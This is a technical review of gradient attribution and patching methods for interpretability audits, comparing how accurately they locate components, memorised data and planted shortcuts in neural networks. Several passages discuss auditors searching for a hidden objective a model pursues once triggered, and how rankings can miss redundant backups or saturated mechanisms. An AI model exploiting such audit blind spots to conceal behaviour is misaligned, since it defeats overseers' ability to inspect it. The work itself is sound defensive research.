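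In a further experiment, which matters more for auditors, the researchers froze the last block and the classifier. Only 25% of the weights could still change, all in parts of the network that mostly rank low by gradient. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, although training took longer. Changing weights in many different parts of a network can therefore suppress a behaviour, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited weights. Ablation has a related weakness, because removing an early component can disrupt a behaviour that later components produce, but it does at least test what the existing weights contribute.

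### From gradient attribution to learned importance

Research on parameter decomposition, an interpretability method, started with gradients and later abandoned them. The method splits all of a network's weights into a sum of pieces, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. A piece can span multiple neurons and attention heads, so the method does not assume that a concept sits in a single component.

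*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD used the gradient of the network's output to estimate how much each piece mattered, then trained the k highest-scoring pieces to reproduce the output on their own. It also trained all the pieces to add up to the original weights and penalised complicated pieces.

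Braun and colleagues took gradients of the output rather than the loss, so these would not have vanished at a minimum of the loss. But they warn that first-order estimates become unreliable when gradients shrink, for instance when a softmax saturates, and list this among the possible reasons why their method was fragile. The method found the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but often only after extensive tuning.

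An error in the ranking does more harm in APD than in a one-off audit, because it becomes part of the decomposition. If the gradient ranking puts the wrong piece in the top k, APD trains that piece to do the job of the correct one. The correct piece gets no training signal from that input, because only the top k do.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimate with a definition based on ablation. The method (SPD) trains small networks to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. It then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A piece with g = 0 must be fully removable, while one with g = 0.95 may shrink by up to 5%. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a piece keeps a high score only if cutting it would change the output.

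SPD recovered the mechanisms in all the toy networks where APD had worked, with less tuning, and in two harder ones where APD had failed. These results support the new method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of dropping gradient attribution, which is only one of four reasons Bushnaq and colleagues give for the improvement. SPD also has no fixed k, sends a training signal to every piece, and drops the penalty on complicated pieces. They blame that penalty for APD's tendency to make pieces too small. In one toy network, APD split a weight matrix into about 100 mechanisms where SPD found one, an error they attribute to a poor choice of k.

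*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the successor to SPD to a real but small language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. It decomposes the model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model uses around 205 at each token position. The method tries random combinations of ablations and also searches for the most damaging one. Every combination of supposedly unimportant pieces should be removable, which is a stricter requirement than being able to remove them all at once. For example, if one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method should count both as important.

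Redundancy is still a problem under this definition. In the third row of the table of two heads, where either head can supply the whole lead, giving one head an importance of 1 and the other 0 satisfies the definition, because cutting the second head by any amount while keeping the first leaves the output unchanged. The penalty favours this solution over marking both heads as important, so an auditor who removed only the components with high scores could leave a working backup in place.

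The learned scores are also approximate. Randomly ablating the pieces that the method scores as unimportant raised the language model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. A 20-step search for harmful ablations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, and a 160-step search produced 25. Ablating certain combinations of low-scoring pieces can therefore seriously damage the model, though the researchers argue that complete robustness to such a search would not be desirable.

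Learning these scores requires training a decomposition for each model, whereas a gradient ranking needs only a few passes. After ablations have determined which pieces matter, the 2026 work still uses gradient attributions to map how the pieces interact.

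## Activation gradients compared with patching

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effects that activation patching would measure, so researchers can check it by patching the same components and comparing the scores. Components with large effects usually score high under both methods, and the scores differ mostly for components with small effects. But some components with large effects get gradient scores near zero, and researchers have identified several causes.

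### How closely the rankings agree

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ran this check on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 attention heads. The model had to continue abstract patterns. For example, after seven words arranged as AAABAAA, the right answer is the word that B stands for. In the corrupted prompts, random substitutions destroyed the pattern. The researchers patched each head's average activation from the clean prompts into the corrupted ones, measured the effect on the right answer, and compared it with the gradient estimate.

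The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, but their Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, was only 0.60. The two lists of the top 20 heads still overlapped by 95%, the top 50 by 90% and the top 150 by 91%.

These figures can all be true because most heads have almost no effect. Suppose 100 of the 5,120 heads have effects of about 50 units, half of them positive and half negative, while the effects of the other 5,020 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A gradient estimate with a typical error of 1.3 units barely changes the scores of the 100 heads but reorders the rest, whose effects are typically smaller than the error. Pearson's correlation is then about 0.98 because a few large values dominate it, while Spearman's rho is about 0.6 because it weights every head equally.

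For a shortlist, the overlaps among the top-ranked heads matter most. The gradient's top 20 missed one of the 20 heads with the largest effects, and its top 150 missed 13 or 14 of the 150. Pinier and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable and that accuracy on one model does not establish the same accuracy on others. Their set-up also favoured gradients. They differentiated the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run, which lacks the pattern that would support a confident prediction, so that probability is unlikely to have saturated.

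They then ranked the heads of other models by attribution patching and removed them, starting from the top. Across 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. The top of the list therefore contains heads that the task needs. But this test can't reveal important heads that the ranking missed, and the random heads came from a different mix of layers.

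*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods' rankings of attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On factual prompts, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B, which means the methods put about 68% of head pairs in the same order in the first model and about 86% in the second. The Spearman's rho of 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B falls within this range, since it usually corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.42.

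Gradient scores can rank components well even when they misestimate the size of each component's effect. For the five components with the largest patching effects in each test, Zhang and Wang also calculated the average error of their gradient scores as a percentage of the range of true effects. This error was 52% for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, where the ranking was best. A method that halved every effect, for example, would still rank the components perfectly. An auditor can therefore use the scores to decide what to test without trusting them as measurements.

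*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports much worse agreement with patching, but for a method that does not use gradients. In two reward models, which score responses in order to train other models, the average Spearman correlations between "attribution" and patching effects were −0.256 and −0.027. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. Attribution here means multiplying a component's output by the weights of the final layer that produces the reward. This captures what the component adds to the reward directly and omits its effects through later layers, whereas backpropagation includes both. In one example, the last MLP had the highest attribution, at 5.60, and the first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. These results are a reason to distrust direct contributions as a guide to causal importance, but they are not evidence against attribution patching.

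### A sigmoid moved from 6 to 0

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows how a gradient can miss a large effect. If patching a component moves x from 6 to 0, the function's value falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but a linear estimate from the gradient at x = 6 gives a drop of only about 0.015.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Actual change | −0.498 |
| Gradient at 6 | −0.015 |
| Gradient at 6 plus the second-order term | −0.059 |
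| Average gradient at five midpoints of the path | −0.498 |
| Gradient at 0 | −1.5 |

The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by −6 gives −0.015, about a thirtieth of the actual change. The second derivative there is about −0.0025, so the second-order term is ½ × (−0.0025) × 36, or about −0.044. Adding this term helps little because the curve is nearly flat at 6 and steepens closer to 0. Averaging the gradient means dividing the path into five equal pieces and taking the slope at the midpoint of each, at 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6. The average slope is 0.083, and multiplying it by −6 gives −0.498.

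The gradient at 0 has the opposite problem. The slope there is 0.25, which predicts a change three times too large. This is the better error for an auditor, since a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If a model performs a behaviour with confidence, it may be safer to take the gradient in the run where the behaviour is absent. However, that gradient estimates the effect of a different intervention, patching a clean activation into the corrupted run. It can also underestimate the effect if the model is just as confident of another answer in the corrupted run.

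### Saturated attention

When only one key changes, the attention weight on its token (the token's share of the head's attention) is a sigmoid of the token's attention score. If a head is saturated, attending almost entirely to one token, the slope of its attention weights with respect to its query and keys is close to zero, even though patching one of them could move the attention elsewhere.

Kramár and colleagues found such cases in Pythia-12B. They plotted each component's true rank against its rank by attribution patching, which placed many components with large effects very low. Queries and keys were especially common among these components, and patching many of them changed the attention weights a great deal.

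Their remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, one combines the query from the other run with the keys from the current run, computes the attention weights that result, and then estimates the effect as

(new attention weights − current attention weights) · ∂M/∂(attention weights)

where M is the target quantity. In the sigmoid example, this would replace the estimate of −0.015 with the actual −0.498 before multiplying by the slope of everything downstream. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. The correction covers only the softmax that a query or key feeds into directly, so saturated attention in a later layer can still hide an effect.

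Researchers disagree about how much saturation matters in practice. Some report that gradient attributions, especially averaged ones, look almost identical to the results of ablating each component. They say the scores are fine on the tasks people have tried, and the hard part is interpreting them. Others object that the method gives low scores to whatever a network has learned to do reliably, which is presumably some of its most important structure. They think success on toy tasks may only mean that those tasks keep the network in a range where it behaves almost linearly.

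The measurements support both sides, for different components. Pinier and colleagues scored the outputs of heads, which come after the head's own softmax, and found that gradients and patching agreed closely at the top of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues found that gradients missed components mainly among queries and keys. The sceptics worry about behaviour such as a hidden objective that a model pursues with complete confidence once triggered, and a test on John and Mary sentences provides little evidence about such behaviour.

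### Attention that moves to a similar token

The slope with respect to an attention score can also vanish when the head has not saturated. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output, the weighted sum of the values, is 1. Removing the first token's score makes the softmax move its weight to the second token, so the output stays at 1. The output drops to 0 only if both scores are removed, which moves the attention to the third token.

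For a head whose output o is a single number, the slope with respect to the score of token j is

∂o/∂a_j = s_j (v_j − o)

where s_j is the token's attention weight and v_j its value. For the first token this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The slope is zero whenever a token's value equals the head's output, so it is close to zero for every token that gets substantial attention if their values are similar.

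This is redundancy within a single head, and patching one key at a time also misses it. Recomputing the softmax does not help with a single key, because the exact effect of changing that key is zero. It can help with the query, because a new query changes all the scores at once and may shift attention to the third token.

Edin and colleagues' method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass. It calculates the slopes of the softmax as if all attention scores were half their size, which spreads the attention more evenly. If the weights in the example are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the first token's slope is about 0.005. Halving the scores changes the weights to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066 and makes the slope at least three times as large, because the third token's value now counts for more. GIM also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant and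 halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities, such as a query and a key. It needs little more compute than an ordinary backward pass.

How well GIM performs depends on the test. Edin and colleagues removed top-ranked components cumulatively and found that GIM was better than attribution patching or integrated gradients at identifying what the output depended on. Zhang and Wang compared scores with the effect of patching one component at a time, and GIM did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. These results are compatible because GIM gives credit to components whose individual removal has no effect, so its scores must differ from the results of removing components individually. Auditors who use GIM should therefore also test the top components in groups, or they may discard the components that GIM was designed to find.

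### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues describe another kind of miss, which can occur when a component affects the output along several routes with opposite signs. Suppose a head directly raises the logit difference by 1.00, and a later layer's response to the head lowers the difference by 0.90. Patching would give a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 11%, the estimated response is −0.999 and the estimated total is 0.001, a hundred times too small.

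Their remedy, GradDrop, computes the scores once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows back through that layer. It then sums the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer version of the example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.001. The final score is 1.01/11, or 0.092, which would put the head back on the list.

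GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or 80 for Llama-3.1-70B, whereas patching every head would take 5,120 forward passes. To check whether cancellation explained the misses, Kramár and colleagues looked at the direct effects of the three MLP components with the most serious misses that GradDrop corrected. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with other routes offsetting most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

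Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both remedies AtP\*. They judge a ranking by how many forward passes it takes to find the most important components by testing them in ranked order, which is close to what an auditor wants to know. Ordinary attribution patching beat the other approximations they tried, and AtP\* did better still. GradDrop looks less attractive if one counts only total compute, because it needs extra passes before any testing, but it reduces misses.

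### Averaging the gradient along a path

The midpoint calculation in the sigmoid example is a simple form of integrated gradients. The method relies on an exact identity:

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

The integral averages the gradient over the straight path from a to a′. If a and a′ are one component's activations and everything else stays fixed, the resulting estimate converges to the patching effect as the number of points grows. But each component has its own path, so it needs its own backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten points per head would take about 25 days on a single GPU for one task on an 8-billion-parameter model. Patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so this version has little practical use.

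Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid the problem by using one path for all components. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the clean and corrupted prompts by taking weighted averages of their token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It runs the model on several blends, averages the gradients, and multiplies the result by the difference in activation between the original prompts. They found five blends were enough, which takes about five times as much compute as ordinary attribution patching. The method also lets researchers use KL divergence, whose gradient is zero only in the unaltered run.

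Using a shared path means blending the prompts, which changes every activation at once, so the average no longer converges to the effect of patching a single component. Accuracy also depends on where the points lie. EAP-IG's five points include the clean prompt but not the corrupted one. The corresponding points in the sigmoid example (6, 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2) give −0.349, which is less accurate than the estimate from the midpoints but far more accurate than −0.015.

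Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. One task measured gender bias as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" after "The nurse said that". For each task, they selected a small set of connections, gave all the others corrupted activations, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Connections selected with EAP-IG preserved the behaviour at least as well as those selected with ordinary attribution patching. Connections selected with actual activation patching sometimes did better than either.

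They also found that a selection can overlap heavily with a known circuit (the set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour) and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. Even a selection with 95% overlap may therefore be inadequate, because the missing component may be essential to the behaviour.

Relevance patching, an alternative that needs only one backward pass, multiplies the change in activation by a relevance signal instead of the gradient (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). Layer-wise relevance propagation computes this signal by passing credit for the output backwards under rules that preserve the total credit from one layer to the next.

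### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang added the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the gradient estimate ∇M · δ to try to find the main source of error. δ is the change in the component's activation, and H is the Hessian with respect to that activation, not the weights. H therefore reflects the curvature of the whole downstream network, including every later softmax and normalisation layer.

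An MLP neuron's own activation function gives a poor estimate of this curvature. Zhang and Wang found that the function's second derivative, though easy to use, was almost unrelated to the curvature of the full network (a correlation of 0.04), and that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger. Correcting the estimates with this local value produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

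They conclude that earlier remedies such as AtP\* are incomplete because they address only local curvature. That is a fair description, but their experiments do not show that the earlier remedies fail. They tested head outputs and MLP neurons, and left AtP\* out of the comparison because it works with different components. In AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax for queries and keys, which feed straight into it.

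Their own correction avoids computing all of H. After one backward pass, they differentiate ∇M · δ to get the vector Hδ, then take its dot product with δ to get the term they need. For large changes in activation, they split δ into K equal steps and correct at each one, which reduces the theoretical bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the sigmoid example, a single correction gives −0.059 and five steps give −0.488.

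The table shows the error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task uses sentences like the one about John and Mary.

| Model and task | Gradient alone | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
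| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

On the names task, curvature accounts for most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama, since correcting for it removes more than 80%. In Pythia-410M, the changes in activation are so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error.

The errors on the factual prompts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along a component's own path should approach the exact patching effect, but with ten points the errors were still 41% and 64%. Using more points may not help. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the error with about 40 points was 18.8%, no better than with ten. Some of the measured error therefore probably comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between what the patch changes and what the path changes. Zhang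 and Wang's diagnosis is convincing for some tasks but does not explain the largest errors they report.

#### Flagging unreliable scores

The size of the second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

which compares the correction with the original estimate. Despite the name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. For the sigmoid at 6, R is 0.044/0.015, or about 3. For the sigmoid at 0, however, R is zero, because the curve has no curvature at its midpoint, even though the gradient there overestimates the change threefold.

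In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them. The flagged group included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Across all the components, about one in six therefore had an error of that size.

Zhang and Wang's Screen-Flag-Fix procedure uses this score to choose which components to correct. It runs attribution patching on every component, flags those with a high R, and applies the second-order correction only to them. On the names task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, using a reported 28% of the compute.

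In GPT-2, such a correction recovers a head that an auditor testing only the top 20 would have missed. L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) ranks 7th by activation patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. At that score, the correction multiplies the estimate by about 2.3, which moves the head up to 12th, although the corrected value is still only about half the true effect. With the correction, the top 20 contains all 20 heads with the largest patching effects, compared with 19 before.

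The second-order term takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, and each head needs its own calculation on each prompt. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. R contains the same second-order term, so anyone who has computed R for a component has already done the work needed to correct its gradient score, and could have patched the component with less compute. Unless someone finds a way to share this work between components, an auditor would do better to patch the doubtful ones.

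The other remedies share computation across components, so they are useful for drawing up a shortlist. The table gives the compute per prompt pair.

| Method | Compute | Grows with the number of components? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | No |
| Query and key correction | Less than two further forward passes | No |
| GradDrop | One further backward pass per layer | No |
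| EAP-IG with five blends | About five times attribution patching | No |
| GIM, relevance patching | About the same as attribution patching | No |
| Second-order correction | About three backward passes per component | Yes |
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component | Yes |

A check that needs less compute would be to compare gradient scores from the clean and corrupted runs, which takes one more backward pass for all components together. In the sigmoid example the two estimates are −0.015 and −1.5, and a hundredfold difference clearly shows that a straight line is a bad approximation. In a real network the two runs differ in every activation, so a large difference would be a reason to patch the component but would not measure the gradient score's error.

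### Rankings across prompts and methods

An accurate ranking for one prompt is of little use if the next prompt gives a different one. Li and Subramani tested how consistent rankings are across prompts, using six tasks in five language models, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they listed the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. They defined a task's circuit as the components on at least half of these lists, then measured what share of a typical list belonged to the circuit.

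| Units ranked | EAP-IG | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Rankings of heads and MLP blocks are fairly stable across prompts, but an auditor who ranks neurons on one prompt will get a list that applies mostly to that prompt.

The larger components were stable because EAP-IG selected many of the same ones for different tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 5.4 points for relevance patching. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks, which made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. An auditor looking for a hidden objective could thus get a stable list of components that the model uses for many tasks. Scoring the same components on unrelated prompts would help to identify any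 that are specific to the objective, since those should rank much higher on the suspicious prompts. Neuron circuits were more task-specific, and removing a task's own neurons harmed performance on it far more than removing another task's.

The choice of method changed which components were selected more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and relevance patching scores on the same prompt had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If the circuits are equally large, the two methods share about 37% of their components on one task, while EAP-IG's circuits for the two tasks share about 72%. Both methods approximate the effect of an intervention, so their disagreement does not show which is more accurate.

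The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Patching*, cite evidence that different corruptions of the same task can lead to systematically different circuits, and that a circuit found with one sentence template does not always carry over to paraphrases. Their own method ranks by weight gradients and needs no corrupted prompts. They report that the ten heads it ranked highest on the names task in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit.

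An auditor who uses attribution patching can repeat it with several corruptions and paraphrases, then test every component that ranks high in any run. Averaging the rankings would give a shorter list but could drop a component that matters only under one phrasing, such as the one that triggers a hidden behaviour.

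## Tests in which the answer was planted

When a gradient ranking agrees with activation patching, the gradient has predicted what patching would measure. But both methods use the same prompts and target quantity, so they can agree perfectly and still miss the mechanism an auditor wants to find. This can happen when a concept score tracks the wrong concept, or when the prompts never activate a hidden objective.

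Researchers can plant the answer by training a model to do something new while controlling what it learns or which weights learn it. They then check whether a method finds the planted part. A miss counts against the method even if patching would have missed the part too.

A successful edit is weaker evidence, as the class-unlearning experiments showed. Wang and Veitch (2024) likewise found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that the best edits at random locations can work as well as aligning the full model.

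Gradients that identify the right pixels may not identify the right attention heads, so a result for one kind of target, such as layers, neurons, pixels or concepts, is weak evidence about other kinds until someone tests them.

### Wrong labels stored in two layers

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether gradients can find the layers that memorised something. They took text classification tasks, such as sentiment or topic, and gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label, which a model can reproduce only by memorising it. They trained just two neighbouring layers on the task with wrong labels: the first two, the middle two or the last two. They also trained all the layers on a second task, so that those two layers would not be the only ones that had changed.

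The experiment used four small 12-layer models: BERT, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia. Each layer's score was the sum of the absolute values of the gradients of its weights, computed from the loss on the mislabelled examples. Accuracy@k is the share of the k highest-scoring layers that are among the two correct ones. Random guessing would give 2/12, or 17%.

The gradient ranking's top layer was correct just over 60% of the time (accuracy@1). For Pythia, accuracy was barely above chance. If Pythia scored 20%, the other three models would have averaged about 73%. An auditor with only Pythia could not have told from the ranking that it was close to random.

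Two methods that replace whole layers were almost always right. One swaps in layers from a model trained on the correct labels, and the other resets layers to their pretrained weights and retrains them on correctly labelled examples. Dankers and Titov caution that these methods suit the test unusually well, because the test also works layer by layer. An auditor may also lack the second model or the correctly labelled examples.

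The gradient reached 60% only after correction. Uncorrected, it tended to overrate the later layers of BERT, and it ranked the final layers highly even in a version of BERT whose layers had stayed frozen. The researchers therefore tried subtracting the gradient on correctly labelled examples and dividing each layer's norm by its norm in the frozen model. They also compared the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) with the usual norm (L2). The table gives the share of top-ranked layers that were correct on the two tasks they used to choose between these options.

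| Model | L1, uncorrected | L1, both corrections | L2, uncorrected | L2, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| OPT | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Pythia | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In OPT, the plain L2 norm did no better than guessing, while the L1 norm of the same gradient was right more than half the time. Dankers and Titov could choose the better norm because they knew the answer on these two tasks. An auditor would have to choose without knowing the answer, or first plant something in a copy of the model to calibrate the method.

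Dankers and Titov trained their model for 50 passes through the data but took their gradients from an earlier checkpoint, saved when training accuracy first exceeded 99.3%, because the final model's gradients had saturated. Auditors usually receive only the final model. The saturation is the clearest case among the planted tests of training weakening a loss gradient. It occurred on examples that the model had learned to fit almost exactly, as theory predicts.

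The real task may also be harder than the test. When all 12 layers were free to learn the wrong labels, memorisation spread across them. Changing any single layer usually made the model forget fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In two tasks examined more closely, between 7 and 10 layers had to be changed before the model forgot all of them. The gradient rankings agreed fairly well with the swapping and retraining results in this setting, but the paper still advises against relying on gradients alone.

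### Sentences written into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted information in individual MLP neurons, which are smaller targets than whole layers. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. They picked 1% of the neurons at random across all layers and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised one new sentence, such as a definition of the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They repeated this for 156 sentences, with a fresh copy of the model and a new random choice of neurons each time.

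Each method then selected the top 1% of neurons in every layer. Recall is the share of planted neurons that the method selected. The gradient method was integrated gradients, with a path from zero to the neurons' actual activations, so the benchmark does not test a single gradient at those activations.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
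| Removing one neuron at a time | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Size of activation | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Integrated gradients did far better than chance but missed most of the planted neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, only about one in eight of the neurons it selected had been planted. Even a longer shortlist, the top 5% of neurons in that model, contained only 27.2% of the planted ones.

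The second row matters most for an auditor. Removing each neuron and measuring the rise in loss is a direct test, yet it found about as many planted neurons as integrated gradients did. Even a perfect approximation to ablation would have scored no higher than this direct test, so the gradient method's low recall is unlikely to come mainly from a poor approximation. An auditor who checked the shortlist by single ablations would not have recovered the missing neurons.

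GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of 48 layers, so 1% is about 3,000 neurons, which together store one sentence. Each contributes little, and neurons that were already useful for predicting the sentence can take their places in the ranking. The learned mask works better because it considers many neurons together. It multiplies every neuron's activation by an adjustable number, then trains these numbers to switch off as many neurons as possible while keeping the loss on the sentence low. This training also uses gradients, but it recomputes them many times with different sets of neurons switched off, instead of ranking neurons using only the intact model.

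When the researchers planted the sentence in only 0.1% of neurons, recall improved. The top 0.5% of neurons in each layer, ranked by integrated gradients, then contained 84.8% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 small, but only 30% to 40% in the three larger models. Ranking by activation size did better in those larger models, with recalls of 31% to 60%. An audit that uses integrated gradients on neurons should therefore also rank them by activation size for comparison, since this needs no backward pass.

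Some of the misses may come from errors in the benchmark's list of planted neurons. A neuron's activation multiplies its output vector, so a neuron that is barely active on the sentence can store almost nothing, however much training changes the vector. The benchmark still counts it as planted. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained weights may not contribute, and suggest that this is less of a problem when only 0.1% of neurons are trained, because the model has fewer neurons in which to store the sentence. But the learned mask was scored against the same list and found about three times as many planted neurons as integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B, so errors in the list cannot explain all of integrated gradients' misses.

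Recall was also higher overall when the methods selected a fixed share of neurons from each layer than when they ranked neurons across the whole model. This supports ranking within layers, but the test's design favours that approach because the planted neurons were chosen at random, so each layer had about the same share of them. A real hidden objective might be concentrated in a few layers.

Chang and colleagues ran a second benchmark on text that the models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, whose true location is unknown. They removed the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the text the model forgot. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons selected by integrated gradients lowered accuracy by 32.3 percentage points on the target text and 4.9 points on other memorised texts. With the learned mask, the drops were 57.7 and 14.7 points. Integrated gradients thus damaged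 the target less but was more selective. The methods ranked in much the same order on both benchmarks, which is some evidence that the planted test measures an ability that carries over to naturally learned text.

### A shortcut planted in the training data

Researchers can also control what a model learns without choosing where in the model it is learned. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a loss gradient can reveal such shortcuts to someone who has the trained model and correctly labelled images but does not know the shortcut. The method ranks concepts, each of which is a direction in the activations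 of one layer, rather than heads or neurons.

The method computes gradients only on images that the model misclassifies. On these images, the correct class has a predicted probability below 0.5, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit has a magnitude of at least 0.5.

Suppose the auditor is examining the class "landbird". The steps are as follows.

1. Cut patches from the images that the model classifies as landbirds and record their activations in the last layer before the classifier. Factor these activations into about ten concept vectors whose entries are all zero or positive, so that the activations for each patch are approximately a sum of a few concepts.
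2. Collect the false negatives (landbirds that the model takes for waterbirds) and the false positives (waterbirds that it takes for landbirds).
3. For each of these images, move the activations a in the direction that lowers the loss:

a′ = a − d∇L(a)

Here d is the step size. Set any negative entries to zero and work out which concepts are active before and after the step.

4. Score each concept by how often the step switches it on in false negatives and off in false positives, and average the two rates.

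The reasoning is that a landbird on water already looks like a landbird but lacks the land background, so correcting the error should add the background concept. A waterbird on land has that background but doesn't look like a landbird, so correcting the error should remove the concept. Suppose the step raises the share of false negatives with an active forest concept from 10% to 80% and lowers the share of false positives with one from 90% to 20%. Both changes are 70 points, so the score is 0.7. A concept for the landbird's own shape might go from 90% to 95% among false negatives and from 15% to 5% among false positives, which gives a score of 0.075.

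Vitry and colleagues flagged concepts with scores above 0.55 and tested the method on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In CelebA the model had to recognise blond hair, and they selected training images so that hair colour correlated strongly with gender. They removed the flagged concepts from the model's activations to see whether it relied on them, and measured accuracy on whichever of the four groups (landbirds on water, for example) the model classified least accurately.

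| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts flagged per model | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Average correlation with the planted attribute, flagged concepts | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Average correlation, other concepts | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original model | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| After removing flagged concepts | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| After removing as many random concepts | 43.7% | 45.4% |

(The correlations average only those that were statistically significant.)

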